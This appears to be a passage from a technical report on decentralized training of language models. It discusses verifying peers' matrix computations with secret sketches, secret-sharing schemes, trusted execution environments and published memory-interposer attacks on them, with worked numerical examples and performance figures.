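Proofs are most useful when the network wants to check work from before a transform. The peer needs its old weights to produce the proof, so it has to keep them until the deadline for challenges has passed, but it never has to send them to anyone. If it has deleted them or left the network, it loses its deposit.

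## Can a checker work from a sketch or a share of the weights?

Zero-knowledge proofs hide a stage's weights from the checker but take far longer to produce than the work they prove. A checker can instead work from a sketch, a short summary of the weights that is enough to test a matrix product. The network can also split each stage's weights into shares on several machines, so that even the peers doing the work never see the weights.

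### Testing a product with a random vector

Rūsiņš Freivalds published the basic test in 1977. Suppose a peer claims that Y = XW. The checker picks a random vector r, keeps it secret and calculates the sketch s = Wr in advance. If the claim is true, then

$$Yr=(XW)r=X(Wr)=Xs.$$

The earlier example had

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad V=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y=XV=\begin{pmatrix}2&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

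With r = (3, 5), the sketch s = Vr is (11, 5), and both Yr and Xs equal (21, 11). If the peer changes the first row of Y to (2, 4), the first entry of Yr becomes 26 instead of 21, so the checker rejects the result.

The sketch saves more storage and computation as the matrix grows. At a width of 4,096, W has about 16.8 million entries and the sketch has 4,096. The checker can regenerate r from a short seed, so it needs to store little else. Testing one token takes 8,192 multiplications instead of about 16.8 million.

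A false result passes only if its error cancels out when multiplied by r. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (2026) gives the example of an error (1, −1), which cancels when r is (1, 1) but not when r is (1, 0). For any error, r has an entry for which at most one value makes the error cancel once the other entries are fixed. If the checker draws each entry from n possible values, it misses a false result with probability at most 1/n, or $1/n^k$ with k independent vectors.

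This only works while r is secret. A peer that knows r = (3, 5) can add (5, −3) to any row, because 5 × 3 − 3 × 5 = 0. It could send (7, 0) instead of (2, 3) and pass.

The sketch also reveals something about the weights, since each one gives the checker 4,096 equations about W. If R is a square matrix whose columns are independent test vectors, and Z holds their sketches, then Z = WR and

$$W=ZR^{-1}.$$

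Two sketches are enough to recover V in the small example. The vector (1, 0) gives the sketch (2, 0), which is the first column of V, and the sketch (11, 5) then determines the second column. At a width of 4,096, recovering the matrix takes 4,096 independent sketches, so a single sketch reveals very little.

### Slalom and its successors

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) used the test to speed up neural networks in an enclave, an isolated part of a processor. The enclave sends each matrix multiplication to an ordinary graphics card in the same machine, checks the answer and calculates the non-linear steps itself. Those steps made up about 1.5% of the work for VGG16, an image classifier. Storing sketches in place of weights cut the model's memory use from 550 megabytes to 36. Throughput was 6 to 20 times as high as when everything ran in the enclave.

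Slalom converts the numbers to integers and tests each layer with two secret vectors. For a 50-layer network, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is below 1 in 22 billion. The enclave can reuse the vectors, but a cheat can learn a little about them from each verdict, so after n checks the chance of accepting a wrong answer may be up to n times higher.

Two recent systems apply the idea to language models.

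- *CommitLLM* is for customers who want to know which model answered them. As LambdaClass' *CommitLLM* describes, the provider commits to a record of its computation and opens parts of it when challenged. The customer holds secret sketches for each type of weight matrix. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, whose researchers helped develop it, reports that recording slows generation by 12 to 14%, and that a routine check of a 70-billion-parameter model takes 1.3 milliseconds per token.
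- Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026), in *Maverick*, replace the secret sketch with an encoded copy of the weights that anyone can prepare and check. The encoding spreads any error over many entries, so the customer needs to test only a few. A laptop without a separate graphics card could obtain 7 to 15 verified tokens a second from a model with 400 billion parameters.

In both systems, the customer recomputes the non-linear steps. To allow for rounding, CommitLLM accepts small differences in attention, the step that combines information from different tokens. Maverick avoids rounding differences in the matrix products by computing them with integers, and it uses floating-point numbers for everything else. This changed perplexity by at most 0.2%.

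Neither system hides the weights. CommitLLM builds its sketches from a public model, and Maverick's encoded copy contains all the weights. Slalom also exposes them to its graphics card. Merbaum and colleagues compare Maverick with MOSAIC, which hides the model from the graphics cards doing the work but doesn't verify their results.

### Sketches of secret weights

Nobody appears to have tried sketches in protocol learning, so the derivations below are new and untested.

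The network first has to decide who makes the sketch. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out that a commitment to secret weights doesn't let an auditor calculate their product with r. The suspected peer could do it, but would then know r. Two other replicas of the stage could help instead. Each picks its own secret vector and sends it to the auditor with its sketch. The auditor adds them:

$$r=r_1+r_2,\qquad s=Wr_1+Wr_2=Wr.$$

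As long as one of the two keeps its vector secret, the suspect can't know r. A dishonest replica could still send a false sketch and make honest work look wrong, so the auditor would need a second set of sketches before punishing anyone.

During training, the auditor could update its sketch without ever receiving W. Let D be the gradient of the loss with respect to Y. The gradient for W is then $X^\top D$, and

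$$(X^\top D)\,r=X^\top(Dr).$$

In the small example, suppose D is the identity matrix. Both sides then equal (8, 6). With a learning rate of 0.1, the sketch changes from (11, 5) to (10.2, 4.4), which is exactly the sketch of the updated weights. Momentum works too, because it is a running sum of gradients. With momentum factor μ and learning rate η, the auditor updates the momentum's sketch u and then s:

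$$u\leftarrow\mu u+X^\top(Dr),\qquad s\leftarrow s-\eta u.$$

The auditor can't check an Adam or Muon update from the gradient's sketch alone, because two gradients with the same sketch can produce updates with different sketches. For example, the one-row gradients (2, 0) and (1, 1) both have the sketch 2 when the sketch is the dot product with r = (1, 1). On its first step, Adam reduces every non-zero entry to its sign, which gives (1, 0) and (1, 1), with sketches 1 and 2. Muon scales each row to length one, which gives sketches of 1 and about 1.41. Pluralis-8B used AdamW and the experiments with boundary transforms used Muon, so this method wouldn't work with either set-up.

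The inputs and outputs are a bigger problem than the optimizer. To test every matrix in a stage, the auditor needs the signals inside the stage as well as those at its boundaries. Each token gives it one row of X and the matching row of Y, which provide 4,096 equations about W, as many as a sketch does. After 4,096 tokens with independent inputs, it can solve Y = XW for the weights. A typical worker in Pluralis-8B processed that many tokens in under half a second. To follow a sketch through training, the auditor would have to see every token, so it would soon know the weights however few sketches it held.

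Existing replicas already hold the weights, so they could use the test without this risk, but a home connection is too slow to make it worthwhile. For a standard four-layer stage of width 4,096, the matrix outputs for one token take up about 590 kilobytes at four bytes per number. A 200-megabit connection can carry the outputs for 42 tokens a second, while a worker in Pluralis-8B could recompute them for nearly 10,000.

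Sketches look more promising for a model in service, where an auditor can check very few tokens. Suppose the network picks one random token per stage each minute, after the peer has committed to its results, and sends that token's signals to a randomly chosen auditor. The auditor also needs the attention keys and values of the earlier tokens, but not the inputs that produced them. If each stage has ten replicas, each replica is checked about every ten minutes. A peer that fakes 1% of its tokens would go uncaught for about 17 hours on average. In that time it would save about as much as it would by faking everything for ten minutes, so a deposit larger than that amount would make cheating unprofitable.

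An attacker with 1% of the auditors would need 409,600 checks, or 284 days, to collect 4,096 tokens from each stage. The attacker could probably build a useful copy sooner, because the signals from real text vary mostly in a limited number of directions. Boundary transforms don't force the attacker to start over, because they leave many of a stage's inner matrices unchanged. A network that lightly fine-tunes a public model would be much more vulnerable. If fine-tuning changes a matrix in only 16 directions (a change of rank 16), 16 token rows and 16 sketches are generally enough to recover the change.

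### Following a boundary transform

The auditor's sketches also have to follow the boundary transforms. When stage i replaces its last matrix V with VT, the old sketch remains correct if the auditor replaces r with $T^{-1}r$:

$$(VT)(T^{-1}r)=Vr=s.$$

With the earlier quarter turn, r changes from (3, 5) to (−5, 3), and multiplying the transformed matrix by the new r still gives (11, 5). Stage i + 1 replaces its first matrix U with $T^{-1}U$, so for that stage the auditor keeps r and changes the sketch from Ur to $T^{-1}(Ur)$, here from (3, 13) to (−13, 3).

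Giving the auditor T for these conversions would expose the bridge matrices, as would giving it to SENTINEL's verifiers. The auditor could instead ask the peer across the boundary, which already knows T, to make the conversion. For stage i, the auditor would send r to stage i + 1 and receive $T^{-1}r$. It would learn what T does to one vector, but would need 4,096 independent vectors to recover T in full.

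But the peer across the boundary then knows r and could pass it to an accomplice at stage i. For stage i + 1, the auditor would send stage i only the sketch Ur, from which an accomplice who holds U could usually solve for r. The arrangement therefore protects the transforms from the auditor but fails if peers on both sides of the boundary collude.

### Splitting one stage among several machines

Secret sharing goes further and hides the weights from the peers doing the work. Suppose the weight 7 is split among three machines, using arithmetic that wraps around at 101. The machines could hold 40, 85 and 84, which add up to 209, or 7 after wrapping around twice. Any two of these numbers reveal nothing about the weight, because the third could be anything from 0 to 100.

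*Multiparty Computation from Somewhat Homomorphic Encryption* (Damgård, Pastro and colleagues, 2012) presented SPDZ, which detects cheating by giving each weight a tag equal to the weight multiplied by a secret key α. If the weight is 7 and α is 5, the tag is 35, and the machines hold shares of it too, such as 12, 60 and 64. A machine that adds 1 to its share of the weight must also add α to its share of the tag to avoid detection. The machines hold α only in shares, so the cheating machine has to guess it. The chance of guessing right is 1 in 101 here and less than 1 in $10^{19}$ with a 64-bit prime.

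Each machine can add shared numbers by itself, but multiplying them requires preparation. The machines need shares of random numbers a and b and of their product c. To multiply an activation x by a weight w, they reveal only the differences e = x − a and f = w − b, then use

$$xw=c+eb+fa+ef.$$

If x = 4, w = 7, a = 10 and b = 2, the differences are e = −6 and f = 5, and the formula gives 20 − 12 + 50 − 30 = 28. Since a and b are random and used only once, e and f reveal nothing about x or w. Before releasing the answer, the machines check the tags of all the values they have revealed by combining them into a single random sum.

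Damgård and colleagues prove that the protocol keeps the inputs secret and exposes false results if at least one machine is honest. Adding an ordinary replica improves checking but makes the weights easier to extract. Adding a machine to a sharing group improves checking and also makes the weights harder to extract, because an attacker must control the whole group to pass false work or read the weights. An attacker with 5% of the peers has a 30% chance of holding at least one of seven ordinary replicas. If the stage instead has seven groups of three machines, the attacker has a 0.09% chance of controlling a whole group.

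The machines can prevent an attacker from slowly collecting shares by refreshing them, which means adding random numbers that sum to zero. A machine that returns to the same position learns only how its own share changed. Unlike two copies of a stage under boundary transforms, its old and new shares don't reveal how to use another machine's old share.

SPDZ is a poor fit for home computers in other ways. Every machine in a group must stay online, because the others can't work without its share. If a tag is wrong, the protocol stops without identifying the cheat, so the network can't fine them. The original version also reveals α at the end, so a network that answers many queries would need either new tags for its weights each time or a variant that keeps α secret.

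### Coded shares that correct errors

Lagrange coded computing handles missing and dishonest workers better. Yu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Lagrange Coded Computing*, split the secret data into K blocks and give each of N workers a coded mixture of these blocks and some random numbers. The workers apply a polynomial f to their mixtures, and a coordinator recovers the K results. The scheme works with ℓ late workers and a cheating workers, and keeps the data secret from any c colluding workers, if

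$$(K+c-1)\deg f+\ell+2a+1\le N.$$

The degree of f is 1 when the workers multiply secret weights by activations they can see, and 2 when the activations are secret too.

For one secret weight, w = 7, with one possible colluder and one possible cheat, the formula gives 1 + 0 + 2 + 1 = 4 workers. The coordinator picks a random line that equals 7 at z = 0, such as 7 + 3z, and gives each worker one of its values at z = 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are 10, 13, 16 and 19. (A real system would use wrap-around arithmetic to hide the weight completely.) To multiply the weight by 2, the workers should return 20, 26, 32 and 38. If the third returns 30 instead, the other three results still lie on the line 14 + 6z, so the coordinator can tell which worker was wrong and recover the correct product, 14, from the line's value at z = 0.

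As a larger example, suppose the network splits a weight matrix into four blocks and must tolerate three colluding workers, two cheating workers and one late worker. It then needs (4 + 3 − 1) + 1 + 4 + 1 = 12 workers if the activations are visible, and 18 if they are secret. Each worker does a quarter of the original multiplication, so 12 workers do three times the ordinary work. Yu and colleagues prove that, apart from a special case with few workers, no scheme with linear encoding can do better on such products.

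However, the number of workers grows quickly with the degree. A polynomial of degree 3 applied four times in a row has degree 81, and the same protections would require 492 workers. The workers therefore have to stop after every product or two while the coordinator decodes and re-encodes the results. A coordinator that sees the activations and the decoded products can solve for the weights, just as an auditor with sketches can, so several machines would have to share its job too.

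### Non-linear functions over slow links

A language model also contains functions that aren't polynomials. Normalization divides by a square root, and softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions, uses exponentials and division. Machines that hold only shares have to replace these functions with comparisons, lookup tables or approximations, and each takes extra communication. Cheng, Xia and colleagues note in *Mosformer* that replacing them with simple polynomials can reduce accuracy by more than 5%.

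Mosformer (2025) uses three machines and tolerates cheating by one of them. It rescales numbers before looking them up, which shrinks a division table from $2^{32}$ entries to under $2^{12}$. Comparing two numbers takes 18 rounds of messages. Cheng and colleagues report that Mosformer runs 3.4 to 5.3 times as fast as earlier three-machine systems that protect against cheating. In one of those systems, Privformer, comparisons took about half the running time on a local network and more than 80% over longer distances.

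These systems are slow even for small models. PUMA and Ditto, which assume that every machine follows the rules, take about 20 seconds per token for the smallest GPT-2 model. Cheng and colleagues report that Mosformer reduces the online time of such systems by a factor of 1.2 to 9. Even a ninefold reduction from 20 seconds would leave more than two seconds per token.

Long distances between the machines would add delay. If a message takes 50 milliseconds to arrive, the 18 rounds in each comparison take 0.9 seconds. Machines can compare many numbers at once, but each layer has to wait for the one before it. An 80-layer model with only four comparisons in sequence per layer would spend nearly five minutes per token waiting for messages.

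*SMASH* (2026) describes a newer system for groups spread over long distances. Its traffic grows in proportion to the number of machines, and it runs up to 18.9 times as fast as existing frameworks. Even if the full speedup applied to the five-minute wait above, each token would still take about 15 seconds. Placing each group's machines close together would reduce the delay, but machines in the same building are more likely to have the same owner, who could combine their shares and read the weights.

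## Can sealed hardware both hide the weights and vouch for the work?

Secret sharing is too slow for a large model on distant machines, but some processors can hide data from their owners without it. These processors have a trusted execution environment, or TEE, a protected area whose memory the owner can't read or alter, even with full control of the operating system. Intel's current version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the protection to some graphics cards.

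A TEE also provides attestation, a signed statement of which software the machine loaded into it. The signature traces back to the manufacturer's key, so anyone can check it remotely. In principle, a network could use this to add replicas and auditors without revealing the weights to their owners.

### A sealed stage, step by step

A newcomer would join a stage as follows.

1. It starts the network's software inside a TEE, and the processor computes a hash of that software.
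2. The software creates a pair of keys, and the secret key never leaves the TEE. The processor signs a statement containing the hash and the public key, and the graphics card adds a signed report of its own.
3. An existing replica, also running in a TEE, checks the signatures and confirms that the hash belongs to approved software. It then encrypts the stage's weights so that only the newcomer's secret key can unlock them.
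4. The newcomer's software decrypts the weights inside the TEE, runs the stage and signs each result.

With secret key sk and hash function H, the signature for one batch could be

$$\sigma=\mathrm{Sign}_{sk}\left(i,\;t,\;C_i,\;H(X_{i-1}),\;H(X_i)\right),$$

where i is the stage, t is the transform step and $C_i$ is a commitment to the weights. The commitment is necessary because attestation covers only the software that the machine loaded at the start, not the weights it received later.

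The next stage checks the signature and continues. Nobody has to repeat the work, so rounding differences between cards don't matter, and there is no error margin for a cheat to exploit. The same software updates the weights and counts the samples it has processed, so signatures can cover those steps too. The code checks in Pluralis's runs had a similar aim, but the owner could tamper with the program while it ran.

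The TEEs can also encrypt the activations they send each other, so owners can't use recorded traffic to train a copy of a stage or solve for a bridge matrix. In the extraction formula, p then stands for the fraction of machines whose TEEs the attacker has broken. If nobody can break one, p is zero and the number of replicas no longer affects secrecy.

### The slowdown on current graphics cards

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares ordinary and confidential runs on one server with eight B200 cards. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) makes the same comparison for inference on a single H100, an older card. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much confidential computing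 slows training when each card holds a full copy of the model.

| Task | Cards | Effect of confidential mode | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, Qwen2.5-72B, patched software | 1 B200 | Usually about 1% less throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference, Qwen3-8B, standard software | 1 B200 | 34–39% less throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference, MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | 8 B200s | About 3% less throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
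| Inference, Mistral-7B | 1 H100 | 15% less throughput | Wang and colleagues |
| Inference, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 H100 | 17.5% less throughput | Wang and colleagues |
| Training, 41B model, 16-bit | 8 B200s | Steps take 13% longer | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training, GPT-2 XL, tuned | 4 GPUs | Steps take 3 times as long | Lee and colleagues |

In Asad and Grunseid's tests, the cards computed at nearly full speed in confidential mode. The delays came from encrypting what passed between chips. Each command from the processor to the card took about 12 microseconds longer, and in the Qwen3-8B test the card also had to wait for each new token to reach the processor before continuing. Better software removed most of both delays. It is unclear how much it could reduce the slowdown in the H100 benchmark, which included no detailed profiling.

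Before tuning, GPT-2 XL ran about 42 times slower than normal in tests by Lee and colleagues, but that figure is probably too pessimistic for newer hardware. NVIDIA had not released drivers for confidential training on several cards, so the team imitated the encryption with their own software. Asad and Grunseid measured real hardware encryption, although they divided their models differently.

None of these tests covers training over the internet. Asad and Grunseid say that pipeline parallelism adds essentially no overhead, but none of the configurations they list uses it. They also note that confidential mode blocks the direct path between a network card and the graphics card's memory. This would slow down a data center but should hardly matter at home, because the encrypted path through the processor carries about 10 gigabytes a second, 400 times as much as a 200-megabit internet connection.

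Loading weights is slower in confidential mode. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) repeatedly swapped models in and out of an H100 and found that throughput was 45–70% higher without confidential mode. A peer that keeps one stage on its card avoids most of this slowdown. Even if every boundary transform required reloading a stage of 900 million weights, loading the 1.8 gigabytes would take half a second at the slowest rate Asad and Grunseid report, or less than 2% of a 30-second interval.

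### Reading memory from outside the processor

Since 2025, researchers have broken the main server TEEs with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module.

| Attack | Published | Memory | Equipment | What it broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | DDR4 | Under €50 | Protected memory on Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | September 2025 | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Attestation on Intel SGX |
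| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Attestation on Intel SGX and TDX, and secret keys on AMD SEV-SNP |
| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | Under $200 | Control of TDX virtual machines and forged attestation, with a smaller effect on AMD |

(SGX is an older Intel TEE that protects single programs, while TDX and SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines.)

TEE.fail exploits the way server processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value while the encryption key stays the same. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, which appear on the wires as 8 and 3. An observer can't decrypt either number, but once they learn that 8 stands for 0, they can read that cell from then on.

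In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues used this to recover the key that certifies an Intel machine's attestations. The attack required physical access and control of the operating system, both of which the owner of a home computer already has. The machine they attacked had Intel's highest trust rating, and the stolen key let them sign false attestations for software running without any protection. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own.

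An attacker could use the same method to get a stage's weights without reading the graphics card's memory. The attacker would forge a statement containing their own public key, and an honest replica would encrypt the stage's weights for them. They could then sign false results with the matching secret key, so one break would defeat both the secrecy of the weights and the check on the work.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a board that silently discards writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data. Memory encryption hides the data but doesn't show whether it is current. The board runs at full memory speed, and an attacker can install it in minutes. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the attacker also needs control of the server's software.

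### What the manufacturers have fixed

Intel and AMD have not fixed the physical attacks. Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks are outside what its technology promises to stop, and AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. An older version of SGX for consumer processors resisted this kind of attack by varying the encryption with every write, but according to *TEE Anchor*, Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

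Manufacturers repair some software flaws. The Tom's Hardware article *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes an attack that let a malicious host read protected memory and forge attestations without physical access to the machine. AMD responded with firmware updates.

Attestation can also fail when the hardware works as intended. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes an attack that redirects a connection so that the sender checks a genuine TEE but encrypts its data for a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven methods of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. A replica sending a stage to a new machine needs protection against it.

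### When the attacker owns the machine

Chuang and colleagues point out that server TEEs are meant for data centers, where the operator keeps strangers away from the machines. In an open network, the TEE has to keep out the machine's owner, who has unlimited time and unrestricted physical access, and can test an attack on a spare machine first. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for attesting work on large models with TDX and H100 cards, excludes physical attacks from its threat model.

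Once attackers can break some TEEs, extra replicas again help verification but weaken secrecy. Attackers who have broken 1% of the machines control at least one of a stage's ten replicas about a tenth of the time, but all ten only once in $10^{20}$ cases. The same distinction between verification and secrecy appears in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses TEEs. The essay also suggests secret sharing between operators as a remedy, though a slow one.

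According to the essay, every network that published a response to WireTap or TEE.fail either already restricted who could run a machine or began to do so. Intel has specified a way for a hosting company to sign a statement that it controls a particular processor, but had not released the tools for this when the essay appeared. A project called Proof of Cloud uses human witnesses to confirm where machines are.

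With such endorsements, anyone could still join protocol learning by renting a machine in an approved data center. But the network would depend on the hosting companies being honest, and it would exclude the home computers it was designed to use.

Phala's dstack is one of two projects that already offer protected AI inference to outside users. It lets developers run software in TDX with few changes. Chuang and colleagues broke two applications that relied on dstack, including an interface for a language model, and showed that the applications could pass NVIDIA's attestation while running without any protection. Phala now supports Proof of Cloud.

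Darkbloom, from Eigen Labs, runs AI models on people's Macs. It uses Apple's security chip to store keys and attest to the device, but it relies on the operating system for isolation and does not encrypt memory. The Ritual essay compares the strength of this barrier to that of a hardened software container, and notes that Eigen Labs runs the central coordinator. Neither project provides evidence about training a model split into secret stages.

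### Home computers and the people who hold the keys

Most volunteers don't own suitable hardware. Lee and colleagues name the H100, B200 and RTX Pro 6000 as NVIDIA cards with confidential mode. These are server and workstation cards, while Pluralis's first public run relied on consumer-grade ones. Confidential mode also needs a processor with its own TEE, and Chuang and colleagues note that Intel requires at least eight memory modules to turn on TDX, its TEE.

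The network's designers also have to decide who can unlock the weights. If a company's server hands out the decryption keys, the company can read the whole model. Replicas could instead pass each stage's weights directly from one TEE to another, with a separate key for each stage. Secret Network, a system for private blockchain contracts, shows the danger of a common key. All its validators shared one master key, which Chuang and colleagues obtained by attacking a single node.

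Whoever approves new software has similar power, because they could approve a version that outputs the weights. The network could require several independent parties to approve each release, and it could publish the code so that others can rebuild it and compare hashes.

The manufacturer remains a weak point in all these arrangements. With the right root keys, it could attest that fake machines are genuine at all 20 stages at once. The Ritual essay speculates that Intel and AMD keep such keys and that a government could demand them. An outsider might also obtain one, since *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting a root secret from an AMD EPYC Milan processor with software alone.

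### Adding boundary transforms

Boundary transforms can limit what attackers gain from breaking some TEEs. Suppose a network of 20 stages moves its machines between stages at random, and an attacker has broken one machine. As that machine moves, the attacker eventually copies every stage's weights, which would form a working model if there were no transforms. Transforms and the joining delay together keep the copies from fitting together unless the attacker can find the bridge matrices from repeated inputs or traffic statistics.

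This works only if a compromised machine can hold just one place at a time. A stolen attestation key might let the thief imitate any number of machines, fill every stage at once and copy a matching set of weights. Intel's attestations contain an identifier for the processor, so the network could allow each processor only one place. But the newer identifier used in hosting companies' endorsements changes after a factory reset, so a banned machine could return as a new one unless the network required a fresh endorsement.

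A machine's owner could also save every encrypted stage it receives for a year, then break the TEE once and decrypt them all. To prevent this, the software should use a new key for each transfer and delete that key afterwards.

The benefit depends on how many of its machines an attacker can break. Suppose an attacker owns 5% of the peers in a network with ten replicas per stage. If it has broken only a fifth of its machines, its effective share is 1%. By Long and colleagues' formula, that lengthens the wait for an even chance of extraction from 44 minutes to 320,000 years. If the attacker can join neighboring pairs of stages, however, the wait grows only from about 19 reassignments to 360. The equipment for DDRop costs under $200 and its designs are public, so an attacker who can break one machine can probably break the rest.

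TEEs would also make it easier to check work across a transform. A SENTINEL verifier could receive each transform matrix and update its running average without its operator seeing the matrix. An auditor could receive archived weights and re-execute disputed work, and this would also catch compromised machines that sign false results. But a compromised auditor could copy those weights, so the network would still need to limit outside audits.
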